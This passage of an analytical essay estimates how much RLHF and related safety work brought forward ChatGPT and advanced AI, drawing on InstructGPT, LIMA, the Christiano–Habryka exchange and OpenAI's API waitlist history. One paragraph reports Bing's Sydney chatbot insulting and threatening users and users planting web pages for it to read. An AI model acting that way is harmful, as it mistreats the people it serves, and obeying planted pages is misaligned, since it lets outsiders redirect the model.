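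The comparison therefore suggests that RLHF brought a real but moderate improvement over good supervised training. It also suggests that a company without RLHF would have had a product to sell in 2022, because OpenAI had one that was made without it.

### Instruction tuning outside OpenAI

Other researchers were already fine-tuning models to follow instructions. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021) describes FLAN, a 137-billion-parameter model that Google researchers fine-tuned on more than 60 existing datasets, rewritten as instructions such as asking whether a film review was positive or negative. The researchers held back whole types of task for testing, and FLAN did substantially better on them than its base model. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021) reports similar work on T0, which often beat models many times its size. Its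 developers released it for others to use.

Both papers appeared in autumn 2021, before OpenAI announced InstructGPT, so the general idea of instruction tuning would have arrived at about the same time without the safety work. One stated aim of FLAN was to make large models useful to "a broader audience", so people who weren't working on safety could already see the commercial appeal.

FLAN and T0 were not yet good assistants. When Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each collection, the resulting models performed about as well as GPT-3 with a well-chosen prompt, and worse than GPT-3 fine-tuned on 13,000 written answers. The public datasets consisted largely of tasks that a computer can mark, such as classification and short questions. Those tasks made up only about 18 percent of what OpenAI's customers wanted, while open-ended writing and brainstorming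 made up about 57 percent. The datasets lacked examples of what customers asked for. OpenAI had those examples because it already had customers, and it could have used them with or without RLHF.

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested how well a model could perform with little supervised data. They fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, Meta's base model, on 1,000 examples. They selected 750 from online forums and how-to guides and mostly wrote the rest themselves. Crowd workers then compared the model's answers to 300 requests with answers from commercial products. They judged the fine-tuned model's answer as good as or better than text-davinci-003's in 65 percent of cases. The figure was 58 percent against Google's Bard, 46 percent against Anthropic's Claude and 43 percent against GPT-4. Zhou and colleagues concluded that a model learns nearly everything it knows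 in pre-training, and that later training mostly teaches it a style of answering.

That conclusion is stronger than the comparison allows. The 65 percent includes ties, and the two models had different base models, so a better base could have made up for weaker training. "LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" also reports that LIMA was less robust than commercial products. The result came in May 2023, half a year after ChatGPT's release. A company in early 2022 could have fine-tuned a model on 1,000 excellent examples, but it wouldn't have known that so few might be enough.

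LIMA offers some evidence on what OpenAI could have gained by spending its ranking budget on more written answers instead. In tests on a smaller model, Zhou and colleagues found that filtering for better answers raised a helpfulness grade by half a point on a six-point scale. More varied requests also helped, but adding more examples of the same kind made little difference. Thousands of extra written answers would therefore probably have narrowed the gap with RLHF only if they had been better or more varied than the first 13,000.

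### The gain in computing power

Some estimates make RLHF look far more valuable. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) compares many ways of improving a finished model by their compute-equivalent gain. This is the factor by which pre-training compute would have to increase for the model to reach the same test score without the improvement. If the model would have needed five times the compute, the gain is 5.

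For InstructGPT's ability to follow instructions, the estimated gain was more than 3,900, the product of a gain of more than 30 from supervised fine-tuning and a gain of more than 130 from RLHF. Those two factors depend on which model sizes were available. The experiment used models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, and 175 is about 30 times 6 and about 130 times 1.3. The second factor therefore means that RLHF improved the answers by more than going from the smallest model to the largest did, but it doesn't show how much more. For the same reason, comparing 130 with 30 doesn't show that RLHF was four times as valuable as supervised fine-tuning.

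Davidson and colleagues call the figure overly optimistic because it measures contractors' preferences, which RLHF had trained the model to satisfy. They found no gain on many standard language tests. On three others, one of truthfulness and two of summarising, the smallest InstructGPT model beat the largest GPT-3, a gain of more than 130. They also warn that a large gain can mean that extra pre-training does little for the task. That is likely here, since a bigger base model gets better at continuing text and may still continue a request with more requests. A good prompt, which requires no training, also improved GPT-3's answers more than making the model 130 times larger did.

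These figures don't translate directly into time saved, because the compute-equivalent gain measures how good the improved model is and was never meant to predict what a developer would do without the improvement. If the computing power used for pre-training grew fourfold a year, for illustration, a factor of 130 would take about three and a half years and a factor of 3,900 about six. Those delays would apply only to a company that could only wait for bigger base models. A real company would have written some example answers, as OpenAI did.

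### Do people prefer aligned models or clever ones?

Most of this evidence relies on people choosing the answer they like better, and people tend to like answers from more capable models. *Safetywashing* measured how strong that tendency is. It combined the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score for each model, using the weighting that best captured the differences between models. It then checked how closely the ranking by capability matched the rankings on two tests of human preference.

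The correlation was 78.7 percent for MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations graded by a language model instead of people, and 62.1 percent for Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena. Ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another, so scores for "alignment with human preferences" were much like any other capability score. Some of the best base models did better on MT-Bench than many chat models.

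A lead in a preference ranking is therefore weak evidence of better RLHF, because it may only reflect a better base model. The correlations don't rule out an effect from training, though. Squaring them gives the share of the variation in ranks that the two measures have in common, about 62 percent for MT-Bench and 39 percent for Chatbot Arena. The remaining 61 percent on Chatbot Arena could include the effects of RLHF, differences in style, and chance. The study also compared only chat models, so it doesn't show how people would have rated the same models without their chat training. InstructGPT remains better evidence on that point because it compared models of the same size built on the same GPT-3.

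### Typical answers and terrible ones

RLHF may do more to prevent rare, terrible answers than to improve typical ones. If so, preference tests would miss much of its commercial value, because a company deciding whether to launch worries about answers bad enough to make the news.

Suppose two models write equally good answers on average, but one writes something appalling once in 1,000 answers and the other once in 10,000. In a test with 300 requests, as in the LIMA study, the worse model has about a 26 percent chance of producing at least one appalling answer, so the two models would most likely tie. In a product that gives a million answers a day, the worse model would produce about 1,000 appalling answers a day and the better one about 100.

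RLHF could plausibly help here because supervised fine-tuning shows the model only good answers. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) explains that RLHF has the model learn from the contrast between its own good and bad answers, so training can discourage mistakes that no human writer would have made. According to the survey, RLHF can also be unstable, needs a lot of data, and works well only if supervised fine-tuning has already produced a strong model.

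Measurements of RLHF's effect are mixed. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) compared models with ChatGPT on harmlessness, using GPT-4 as the judge. The English-language model lost 45 percent of the comparisons after supervised fine-tuning and 24 percent after RLHF. The Chinese-language model's losses fell from 37 to 29 percent. An answer can lose to ChatGPT's without being harmful, but the declines fit the theory.

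InstructGPT's results on made-up information and toxic language are harder to interpret, and neither shows that RLHF cut the rate of bad answers below what good supervised training could achieve. When summarising a text or answering questions about it, InstructGPT made up information 21 percent of the time, against 41 percent for GPT-3. Since GPT-3 is the base model, supervised fine-tuning could account for some or all of the improvement. The supervised model produced less toxic language than any other model, including the RLHF model, but contractors also liked its answers least in that test, and Ouyang and colleagues suspected that its low toxicity came from writing very short or broken text. When OpenAI released text-davinci-003, Jan Leike, one of the leaders of its alignment team, wrote only that the known faults would "hopefully" be rarer and less severe, according to The Decoder's *GPT-3.5*.

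LIMA shows how far a small supervised dataset can fall short on safety. Its 1,000 training examples included 13 refusals of harmful requests. The trained model responded safely to 80 percent of 30 sensitive requests, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. It could refuse an obviously harmful request, such as one for a celebrity's address, but often missed malicious intent that was only implied. Few companies would want to offer such a model to the public, though they could write more safety examples.

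The most dramatic case was Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which opened to its first users in February 2023 and sometimes called itself Sydney. It insulted and threatened some of them, and its strange conversations were soon widely reported. Outsiders guessed that Microsoft had trained it with supervised fine-tuning and without RLHF. People who thought RLHF had been essential to ChatGPT saw Sydney as the comparison they had lacked, because a large company had used the next best method for several months and the product was, they thought, not commercially viable. ChatGPT had by then faced plenty of hostile users without anything comparable happening. One person offered to bet that if Microsoft tried to fix Sydney with supervised training alone, it would keep failing in much worse ways than ChatGPT.

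The other side blamed poor training data. Sydney often repeated itself, but text-davinci-002 and Google's early LaMDA chatbot did not, even though neither had gone through RLHF in the strict sense. Good supervised training could evidently prevent at least that fault. Sydney also searched the web while it talked, and some users planted pages for it to find, a kind of attack that ChatGPT did not face.

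The data explanation seems at least as likely, and Sydney is weak evidence either way. Nobody outside Microsoft knew how the company had trained it, and the two chatbots differed in too many ways to isolate the effect of RLHF. Microsoft was also able to keep the chatbot running by a cruder method, limiting the length of conversations, since the worst behaviour tended to come in long ones. Even if Sydney shows that supervised fine-tuning can go badly wrong, so can RLHF. *FLASK* (2023) compared an open chatbot, Vicuna, with a version given additional RLHF. The additional training improved logical thinking but made most other skills worse, and the researchers suspected that the RLHF data was of lower quality than the original fine-tuning data.

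So the case that RLHF made chatbots safe enough to launch rests on a good theoretical reason, one favourable comparison of harmlessness, and a disputed anecdote. It could well be right, but confirming it would require comparing how often two otherwise identical models, one with RLHF and one without, gave seriously bad answers over many thousands of conversations with people trying to provoke them. Nobody seems to have published that comparison for the models of 2022.

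### When a program can check the answer

Much of the training that now follows pre-training needs no human preferences. The model attempts a mathematics problem or a programming task, a program checks the result, and training reinforces the attempts that succeed. Davidson and colleagues describe an early, similar method from 2022. A language model wrote programming puzzles and solutions, a Python interpreter ran the solutions, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on the ones that worked. The smallest model gained more from this than it would have from 22 times as much pre-training. In a related experiment, a small model trained on a larger model's solutions improved its success rate by 14 percentage points when the solutions were unchecked and by about 31 points when they were checked.

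Where such checks exist, they have an advantage over RLHF, because a reward model can overrate a wrong answer that sounds convincing, while a failed test is strong evidence that the answer is wrong. RLHF probably now accounts for a smaller share of a model's usefulness for programming or mathematics. It should matter more where no program can judge the answer, such as in deciding whether a letter of condolence is tactful or an explanation suits a six-year-old. Even there, AI feedback has been an alternative to human comparisons for years. Zhou and colleagues note that the version of Claude they tested in April 2023 had been trained with it.

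Searches found no experiment from 2025 or 2026 that compared versions of a current model trained with and without RLHF. Caoui's recent estimate of what users gain from better tone and formatting doesn't isolate RLHF's contribution, because supervised examples and AI feedback can also teach those qualities.

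## How many weeks did RLHF save through ChatGPT?

A moderate improvement in a model's answers could have had a large effect on the industry if it determined whether ChatGPT became popular. In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release, Paul Christiano defended his early work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, and Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued with him in the comments about the size of that effect.

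They were estimating how much sooner advanced AI (AI that matches people at nearly everything) would arrive, not how much sooner ChatGPT arrived. If ChatGPT launched ten weeks early, advanced AI might arrive only one or two weeks early, because most of the work towards it would have gone on anyway.

### Ten billion dollars

Christiano argued that RLHF made little difference to revenue at the time. He thought that imitating good answers worked nearly as well, and that somebody was more certain to develop RLHF as it became more valuable. Habryka found this baffling so soon after ChatGPT's success, because he saw RLHF as almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He guessed that ChatGPT was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, because it started a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation.

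Christiano called this unreasonable, since similar credit could go to many other causes, and asked how much investment there was in total. Habryka guessed $200 to $500 billion for 2023, with about $100 billion in start-ups and new organisations and most of the rest inside companies such as Google and Microsoft. He thought the total might vary by half from year to year, and that half of this variation depended on which products succeeded. Product success would then account for $50 to $125 billion of the variation, and ChatGPT's $10 billion would be 8 to 20 percent of that.

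Christiano had not realised that Habryka was defining AI investment so broadly. Against such a large total, $10 billion was an increase of 2 to 5 percent, which he was "probably happy to agree" with. He guessed that an increase of this size would bring advanced AI one to two weeks closer, or less than a week if it lasted only one year. Overall, he thought that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed advanced AI by one to four weeks.

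His conversion from money to time is close to the result of simple arithmetic. If progress were proportional to investment, 2 to 5 percent more money for one year would save 2 to 5 percent of a year, or 1 to 2.6 weeks. Diminishing returns would lower that figure, and an increase that lasted several years would raise it.

Habryka's own estimate was 8 to 16 weeks. He expected ChatGPT's $10 billion to go more directly towards advanced AI than most AI investment, and guessed that each dollar would have three to five times the usual effect. Multiplying Christiano's one to two weeks by three to five gives 3 to 10 weeks. Habryka's estimate was higher because he also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race much worse, and expected the extra money to attract more. When he later read that ChatGPT might be the fastest-growing consumer product in history, he raised his estimate of its impact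 by half, which would make it 12 to 24 weeks.

Christiano's guess of "a few days" covers his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, which included early training of language models as well as RLHF, so it doesn't measure how much time RLHF alone saved through ChatGPT. He guessed that this work sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years, and 0.3 percent of four years is a little over four days.

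### The sum under both sets of inputs

Habryka's estimate of 8 to 16 weeks is for ChatGPT as a whole. He credited at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, which implies at least 4 to 8 weeks for RLHF. Christiano gave no percentage, but he thought supervised fine-tuning on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect. The table uses 10 percent for him as an illustration.

| | Christiano | Habryka |
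|---|---|---|
| AI investment in 2023 | $200–500 billion (Habryka's guess) | $200–500 billion |
| Extra investment due to ChatGPT | $10 billion (Habryka's guess) | $10 billion |
| Increase | 2–5% | 2–5% |
| Time saved by that money | 1–2 weeks | 3–10 weeks |
| Time saved by ChatGPT in all | 1–4 weeks | 8–16 weeks |
| RLHF's share | 10% (illustrative) | 50% |
| **Time saved by RLHF through ChatGPT** | **1–3 days** | **4–8 weeks** |

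At the midpoints, Christiano's inputs give about two days and Habryka's give six weeks. Christiano's result rises from two days to a little over a week if we change only the time saved by ChatGPT, from 2.5 to 12 weeks, or only RLHF's share, from 10 to 50 percent. The two inputs therefore matter about equally here, but the share is more uncertain, because it could be close to zero if supervised fine-tuning would have done just as well. The investment total matters less, since moving across Habryka's range changes the result by a factor of two to two and a half.

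One commenter thought that total was far too high. If four big companies each spent $50 billion, paid average salaries of $300,000 and spent twice as much on equipment as on pay, each would need about 55,000 people working on AI, out of a total staff of 100,000 to 200,000. The commenter guessed that the big companies spent about $50 billion between them. This lower total makes ChatGPT look more important, because $10 billion is 20 percent of it, which would save 8 to 10 weeks at Christiano's rate of 0.4 to 0.5 weeks per percent. Counting only the companies closest to advanced AI makes much the same adjustment as Habryka's multiplier of three to five, so an estimate should use only one of them.

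### What has happened to the money since

Searches found no measured total for 2023 that uses Habryka's broad definition, so his $200 to $500 billion remains a guess. The $10 billion was a reasonable order of magnitude and may have been too low. Kevin Roose reported in a New York Times column, reprinted in *ChatGPT Is Kicking Off an A.I. Arms Race!* (Picciano, 2023), that OpenAI had reached a $10 billion deal with Microsoft by early February 2023. Google had declared a "code red" and was rushing more than a dozen AI products forward, and China's Baidu was preparing a chatbot similar to ChatGPT.

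ChatGPT can't be credited with the whole Microsoft deal. Microsoft had already invested $1 billion in 2019, and Christiano pointed out that much of OpenAI's value came from its programming and image models and from GPT-4, which it had not yet released. The reaction of other companies is better evidence for Habryka's position. The journalist Karen Hao, who wrote a book about OpenAI, concluded that Chinese companies and OpenAI's American rivals did not spend freely on very large models until ChatGPT showed that such models could sell.

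极客公园's *Chatgpt发布4周年* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, reports that ChatGPT grew from 100 million weekly users in November 2023 to 1.2 billion in autumn 2026, with more than 50 million paying subscribers. At $20 a month, the price of the first subscription, those subscribers would pay $12 billion a year. Investors would probably have found other reasons to put money into AI, so this revenue doesn't measure what ChatGPT added. But if ChatGPT added $50 billion to Habryka's total for 2023 instead of $10 billion, and the time saved rose in proportion, Christiano's conversion would give 5 to 10 weeks.

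### Why people flocked to ChatGPT

OpenAI built ChatGPT on GPT-3.5, a newer base model than GPT-3 that finished training at the beginning of 2022. Habryka was therefore mistaken that RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, which was his reason for giving RLHF at least half the credit. John Schulman, who led the team that built ChatGPT, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2024 that GPT-3.5 was quite good at language and code, and that the team soon found it could help with programming. ChatGPT also seemed to remember more of a conversation than earlier models. One commenter in the 2023 exchange attributed this to a longer context window (the amount of text a model can take into account at once), which RLHF doesn't lengthen.

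Christiano thought the packaging mattered most. Earlier models were tools for developers, but OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk to ordinary users, and anyone could try it easily. The public had not noticed how far language models had come since GPT-3, or even how good GPT-3 was, so a lot of people were astonished at once. Christiano expected the public to catch up soon anyway, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4.

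The people who built ChatGPT mostly agree that its ease of use mattered. Schulman told Heaven (2023), in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, that it scored about the same as earlier models on standard tests but was "more accessible and usable". Liam Fedus, another of its builders, told Heaven that adding conversations to the training data had made a big difference. These conversations could also have improved a supervised model without RLHF. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave RLHF more credit. In March 2023 he said that usability was what mattered, "both the RLHF and the interface to it" (The Singju Post, *Transcript of Lex Fridman Podcast with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*). But Jan Leike told Heaven that the team did not understand why ChatGPT had spread so fast, so these explanations are guesses.

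A chat interface was clearly not enough. Meta had released a chatbot called BlenderBot months before ChatGPT, and it flopped. Christiano replied that earlier chatbots had far weaker underlying models than GPT-3.5. This seems right, but it means that the free web page doesn't explain most of ChatGPT's success either.

In a January 2023 interview, *Transcript of Sam Altman’s interview touching on AI safety*, Altman said that the model behind ChatGPT had been available to developers for about ten months, and that OpenAI kept urging people to build a chatbot with it, but nobody quite did. He concluded that the pieces had been there for some time. Commenters doubted that this was a fair test of outsiders, because OpenAI had long banned most of the interesting uses of chatbots and let developers fine-tune GPT-3 but not GPT-3.5. Altman probably meant the supervised text-davinci-002, so developers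 also lacked whatever RLHF added.

The best argument for giving RLHF a large share of the credit is that ChatGPT may have had to reach a certain quality to become popular. Schulman told Manke, in an interview for UC Berkeley, that ChatGPT was perhaps just good enough at not making things up for the public to like it. If so, a slightly worse chatbot might have drawn only minor interest, and RLHF could deserve half the credit or more even though it improved typical answers only moderately.

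Schulman also gave the best evidence for the opposing view. Dwarkesh Patel, the host of the Dwarkesh Podcast, asked him whether an outsider could have made ChatGPT by fine-tuning GPT-3.5. Schulman said that one round of training on human-written answers would not have been enough, but that several rounds, in which people edited the model's own answers, could have come "pretty close" without any reinforcement learning, though it would have taken real work. This is almost exactly the comparison that matters, and Schulman had built the product and no longer needed to sell it as a breakthrough. His answer suggests that RLHF's share was less than half, perhaps 10 to 30 percent, though that range is a judgement and could still be wrong if the threshold argument holds.

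### How many weeks to ChatGPT?

RLHF's effect on ChatGPT's launch date is easier to reconstruct, because people at OpenAI have described the months before the launch. The team worked on a chat assistant for most of 2022 and tested it on 30 or 40 friends and family members. They liked it, but "no one really raved about it", Schulman told Manke. GPT-4 finished training in August, and staff became much more excited about that model.

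In the autumn, OpenAI shelved the chatbot to focus on more specialised products, according to a Forbes report quoted by Willison (2025). Those products did not become popular inside the company, and AI image generators were attracting attention outside it, so OpenAI revived the chatbot. In mid-November, executives told staff to release a chatbot within two weeks, and ChatGPT came out 13 days later. Roose reported that some of the executives feared a rival would launch one first, and that they also wanted feedback to improve GPT-4.

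Hardly anyone at OpenAI expected much from ChatGPT. Greg Brockman, the company's president, predicted "no more than one tweet thread with 5k likes", according to a press account quoted by New Savanna (2023). Employees who bet on how many people would use it in its first week guessed 100,000 at most, according to a report quoted by Willison (2023), but ChatGPT had a million users in five days.

The executives' decision therefore determined when ChatGPT launched. A usable chatbot had existed for months, so RLHF, or the training that replaced it, could have taken somewhat longer without delaying the launch. Suppose, for illustration, that the chatbot was good enough to release on 1 August, and that supervised fine-tuning would have taken ten weeks longer to reach the same quality. The chatbot would still have been ready by 10 October, well before the launch on 30 November, so RLHF would have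 saved no time. If supervised fine-tuning had taken 20 weeks longer, the chatbot would have been ready on 19 December, and RLHF would have saved just under three weeks.

OpenAI checked the chatbot's safety before release. Schulman told Heaven that the company was satisfied if ChatGPT did better than models already on sale, especially at getting facts right, and that limited tests suggested it did. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy, said the model had learned to refuse many requests just from people's preferences. A model without RLHF might have failed the check, though text-davinci-002, which was trained without RLHF, was already on sale.

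One commenter on Altman's interview argued the opposite, that an alignment team's work on InstructGPT made ChatGPT arrive "far earlier" and sent billions of dollars into AI. That work gave the chat team a tested method, trained contractors and experience with real customers. Without it, the chat project might have started later or gone more slowly. But the commenter doesn't say how much earlier, and OpenAI had a working chatbot for months before releasing one, so only a delay longer than that would have pushed back the release.

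### The chatbots that Google and Anthropic held back

Google and Anthropic also had chatbots in 2022 but kept them private. Google researchers had described Meena and then the more advanced LaMDA. Schulman recalled on the Dwarkesh Podcast that these were very good at chatting, but more for fun, such as pretending to be a character, than for work, such as improving code. In February 2023, a Google spokesperson was still saying that the company was testing its AI internally "to make sure it's helpful and safe" (Fortune, 2023).

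Google opened its chatbot Bard to the public in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT appeared. It probably did not solve in those months the accuracy and reputation problems that had held it back for years. More likely, Google accepted a lower standard because ChatGPT had made delay a bigger business risk. That makes it less likely that a lack of safety techniques had kept Google from launching, and that RLHF saved it many months.

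Anthropic finished training its chatbot, Claude, in summer 2022. According to Perrigo's *Inside Anthropic*, Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, knew that releasing it could bring fame and fortune to the start-up of about 50 people, but he worried about the consequences. In February 2026, Amodei said that Anthropic had held Claude back because it feared starting an arms race and not having enough time to make such systems safe, NDTV reported. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026) quotes him calling the decision "very commercially expensive".

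Amodei has an interest in telling the story this way, but a commenter on Altman's interview had already said much the same in January 2023. The commenter wrote that Anthropic had long had an extremely similar assistant and used it for research without publicizing it, even though the company believed demonstrations would help it raise money. Anthropic's researchers had published their work on RLHF by then, so having the technique evidently didn't lead automatically to a launch.

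Google's case shows that a rich competitor could have a capable chatbot without RLHF and still not launch it. Anthropic could have replaced ChatGPT quickly, but many of its founders had worked at OpenAI, some of them on RLHF, so its case is weak evidence of how soon an unrelated group would have developed the technique. One forum commenter thought it about 30 percent likely that OpenAI built ChatGPT largely because someone there had seen or heard about Claude.

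### From an earlier ChatGPT to earlier advanced AI

If OpenAI had not released ChatGPT, its next product would most likely have taken ChatGPT's place. Roose reported that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4 in early 2023, along with a few chatbots that would let people try it. GPT-4 came out on 14 March, 15 weeks after ChatGPT. If GPT-4 would have caused the same public excitement on its own, launching ChatGPT brought that excitement forward by about 15 weeks.

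The effect on advanced AI is smaller, and a simple model shows by how much. Suppose the excitement raised the pace of AI progress by a fraction g, and ChatGPT brought it forward by w weeks. In those weeks the industry did extra work that would have taken g·w weeks at the old pace. At the new, faster pace, the same work takes less time, so advanced AI arrives sooner by:

time saved = w · g / (1 + g)

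With w at 15 weeks, a 20 percent faster pace saves 2.5 weeks, a 50 percent faster pace saves 5, and a doubled pace saves 7.5. Christiano's one to four weeks correspond to a pace 7 to 36 percent faster. Habryka's lowest figure, 8 weeks, requires the pace to have more than doubled, and no increase in pace could save his highest, 16 weeks, in this model. He could be right only if GPT-4 would not have caused the same excitement, or if ChatGPT changed the industry in ways a later launch would not have, such as by bringing in competitors who would otherwise have stayed out.

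Habryka worried more about competitors than about how many weeks RLHF saved. He thought Google and Microsoft were less careful than the leading AI labs, and that regulation would be harder to pass once both companies were committed to AI. Other commenters replied that large companies often welcome rules that burden smaller rivals, and that sudden progress might make the public demand regulation. Either effect could matter more than a month's difference in timing.

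If RLHF accounts for 10 to 30 percent of the 2.5 to 7.5 weeks, it saved roughly two days to two weeks. This estimate is illustrative and rests on two judgements, RLHF's share and the change in pace. It also assumes that GPT-4 would have succeeded without RLHF, which is not certain. Schulman said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that early versions of GPT-4, trained with OpenAI's full instruction-following method, gave occasional amazing answers but also made things up and were sometimes "pretty unhinged". If a GPT-4 without RLHF had put people off, the excitement might have been delayed by much more than 15 weeks, until somebody found a better method.

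### Would a delay have lasted?

Christiano also argued that slowing AI down by avoiding RLHF would achieve less than it seemed to. People would keep underestimating what models could do, and investment would stay low. When they discovered what the models could do, they would spend heavily all at once, and progress would be faster and more abrupt than if they had learned gradually. People who study AI risk call this build-up of unused potential an overhang.

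Christiano's concern was partly about the cost of the most advanced systems. He would much prefer that training the first AI able to transform society cost $10 billion rather than $1 billion, because spending that starts low can grow very quickly. He also put less value on extra time before researchers had systems close to the dangerous kind to study, because he expected most useful safety work to happen after that point. Overall, he thought these effects would cancel most of the benefit of a delay. For illustration, if they cancelled three quarters of it, a four-week delay would be worth one week.

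ChatGPT's release is some evidence for this. OpenAI had sold similar models for most of a year, but few people noticed until ChatGPT came out, and Google then treated it as an emergency. If the public had followed each improvement since 2020, the reaction would probably have been calmer. Altman made a related argument for releasing models gradually, so that people and institutions could get used to them.

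But an overhang can grow only if the things needed for a fast catch-up keep accumulating during the delay. Ideas would accumulate and chips in general would improve, but AI data centres mostly wouldn't get built, because companies build them when they expect customers. After the launch, OpenAI's engineers had to take computing power from other projects to keep ChatGPT running, and it still had frequent outages. If the boom had started later, the industry would have faced the same shortages and could not have made up all the lost time at once. Searches found no test of how much of a delay the industry would recover, but Christiano's "most" looks too high for a delay that also held back the building of data centres.

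### Did OpenAI build bigger models so that it could use RLHF?

Some people think that safety researchers are too few to have sped up AI much by any route. One commenter on Altman's interview reasoned that 10 percent more people working on AI capabilities would speed up progress by only about 3 percent, because researchers get in each other's way and computing power is limited. Safety researchers aren't trying to speed up progress, so if they made up 10 percent of the field, they would speed it up by less than 1 percent.

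That may well be right as an average, but 1 percent is not negligible. It amounts to two weeks over the four years from 2017 to 2020, and about five weeks over ten years. An average is also a poor guide to RLHF, which is probably the most commercially successful idea safety researchers have had. The commenter accepted that the facts of a particular case could overturn the general estimate, but thought safety-minded people had sped up AI mainly by deliberately helping to train GPT-3, and hardly at all through side effects of safety research.

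In a recorded conversation among Anthropic's founders, Amodei said that the whole reason for scaling up language models at OpenAI, where he then worked, was that the existing ones weren't smart enough for RLHF. Another founder added that the safety team also did this work to forecast AI trends, so that people would take its concerns seriously. Amodei had given a similar reason in 2019, when he told Hao that his team wanted a language model that people could give feedback to and have a meaningful conversation with about human values. OpenAI's first GPT model was too limited for this, so safety researchers helped train larger ones, which led to GPT-2.

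If this is right, RLHF sped up AI before anyone had used it in a product, and the estimates by Christiano and Habryka leave out what may be its largest effect. Habryka thought that the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 had done more for AI investment than the step from GPT-3.5 to ChatGPT. If the safety team's scaling work brought models of GPT-3's size forward by a year, and there was a one in four chance that nobody at OpenAI would have done that work without RLHF as a goal, then RLHF brought ChatGPT forward by an expected three months. That is far more than it seems to have done by improving the chatbot. Both numbers are invented, and nobody has good estimates of either.

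The one-in-four estimate could easily be too high, because others at OpenAI wanted bigger models for their own reasons. Alec Radford had built the first GPT model and was already planning a larger one. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, believed in scaling, and Altman wanted to take the biggest gamble the company could afford. By the time of GPT-3, according to Hao, Amodei was also arguing that OpenAI should extend its lead over competitors, which is a reason to build a large model whether or not RLHF exists. RLHF is therefore a better explanation for GPT-2 than for GPT-3. Christiano, too, thought that safety-minded people had sped up AI more by training language models than by developing RLHF. But if they trained those models partly in order to use RLHF, some of that effect should be attributed to RLHF.

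## Did content filters open the first AI products to the public?

OpenAI has twice credited safety work with letting it open a product to anyone who signed up. The first was the GPT-3 API (application programming interface), which lets other companies' software send text to the model and get text back. OpenAI (2021) ended the API's waitlist on 18 November 2021 and said that "safety progress" had made this possible. The second was DALL·E 2, which makes pictures from written descriptions. OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022), published on 28 September 2022, also credits better safety systems.

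Companies often make such claims when they launch a product. OpenAI published a good deal about both products in the months before they opened, so outsiders can check which safeguards were new and what else had changed.

### GPT-3's 17 months behind a waitlist

When the limited release began in June 2020, OpenAI (2020) said it could not foresee everything people would do with the model. Staff approved each customer and reviewed each application before it went live, asking how open-ended it was, who would use it and how the developer planned to deal with misuse. OpenAI also said many of its models were very expensive to run.

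OpenAI wanted revenue, so keeping customers out was costly. Vanian (2020) reported in *Buzzy research lab OpenAI debuts first product* that OpenAI had set up its for-profit arm to help pay enormous computing bills. *OpenAI Ends GPT-3 API Waitlist* (2021) quotes Bakz Awan, who made YouTube videos about GPT-3, saying that OpenAI had "intentionally stunted growth by withholding it". OpenAI therefore probably had a serious reason to limit access, but that reason could just as easily have been computing capacity as safety.

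Paid plans for GPT-3 began in October 2020 at $100 a month, according to The Next Web. In March 2021, OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021) reported that the model was producing 4.5 billion words a day and that a content filter was already in use. The filter sorted text into safe, sensitive and unsafe, and OpenAI had tuned it to be cautious, so it flagged a lot of harmless text. In August 2021, the Israeli start-up AI21 Labs opened a slightly larger model, Jurassic-1 Jumbo, to anyone.

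| Date | Users and prices | Safeguards | Rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Approved customers only, free at first | Vetting of customers, review of each application | |
| October 2020 | Paid plans from $100 a month | | |
| March 2021 | Tens of thousands of developers, over 300 applications | Content filter in use | |
| August 2021 | | | Jurassic-1 opens to anyone |
| November 2021 | Open sign-up in supported countries | Review and monitoring continue, narrower filters in testing | |

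The safeguards that OpenAI listed in November were the InstructGPT models, a tool for answering questions more truthfully, the content filter, the review of applications, and monitoring for misuse. OpenAI had already been reviewing applications since 2020, customers had been trying InstructGPT models since about the start of 2021, and the filter had been running for nearly eight months. If the lack of a filter had been what was delaying the release, OpenAI should have opened GPT-3 in the spring. The company may have spent the extra months making the filter more accurate, but the fault it had admitted to was flagging too much, which annoys customers and is hardly a reason to keep them out.

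Gaps in the filter did not stop the launch either. SuperSummary's *Empire of AI*, a study guide to Karen Hao's book about OpenAI, says that the company began building automated moderation to deal with problems such as child sexual abuse material, which GPT-3 had produced through a start-up's product. In November 2021, OpenAI was still testing filters for particular kinds of content. Its system could not reliably tell harmful uses from acceptable ones, so OpenAI banned adult material from the API and opened it anyway.

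Monitoring is a more likely explanation than content filters. Without a waitlist to screen out spammers, staff have to catch them after they get access. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) says the company ended the waitlist once it was more confident in its ability to catch and deal with misuse. By March 2022 it had stopped hundreds of people or groups from misusing GPT-3. It had prepared mainly for political disinformation and malicious code, but it also found spam for dubious medical products and people acting out racist fantasies. Peter Welinder, a vice president at OpenAI, said the rate of misuse had been "really, really low", according to Axios' *OpenAI's GPT-3 gets a little bit more open* (2021).

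OpenAI could learn most of this only by running the service and watching real customers. If it needed that experience before opening the service to the public, the limited release was itself the safeguard, and researchers could not have changed the timing much by publishing a method or keeping one secret.

### Chips, prices and AI21

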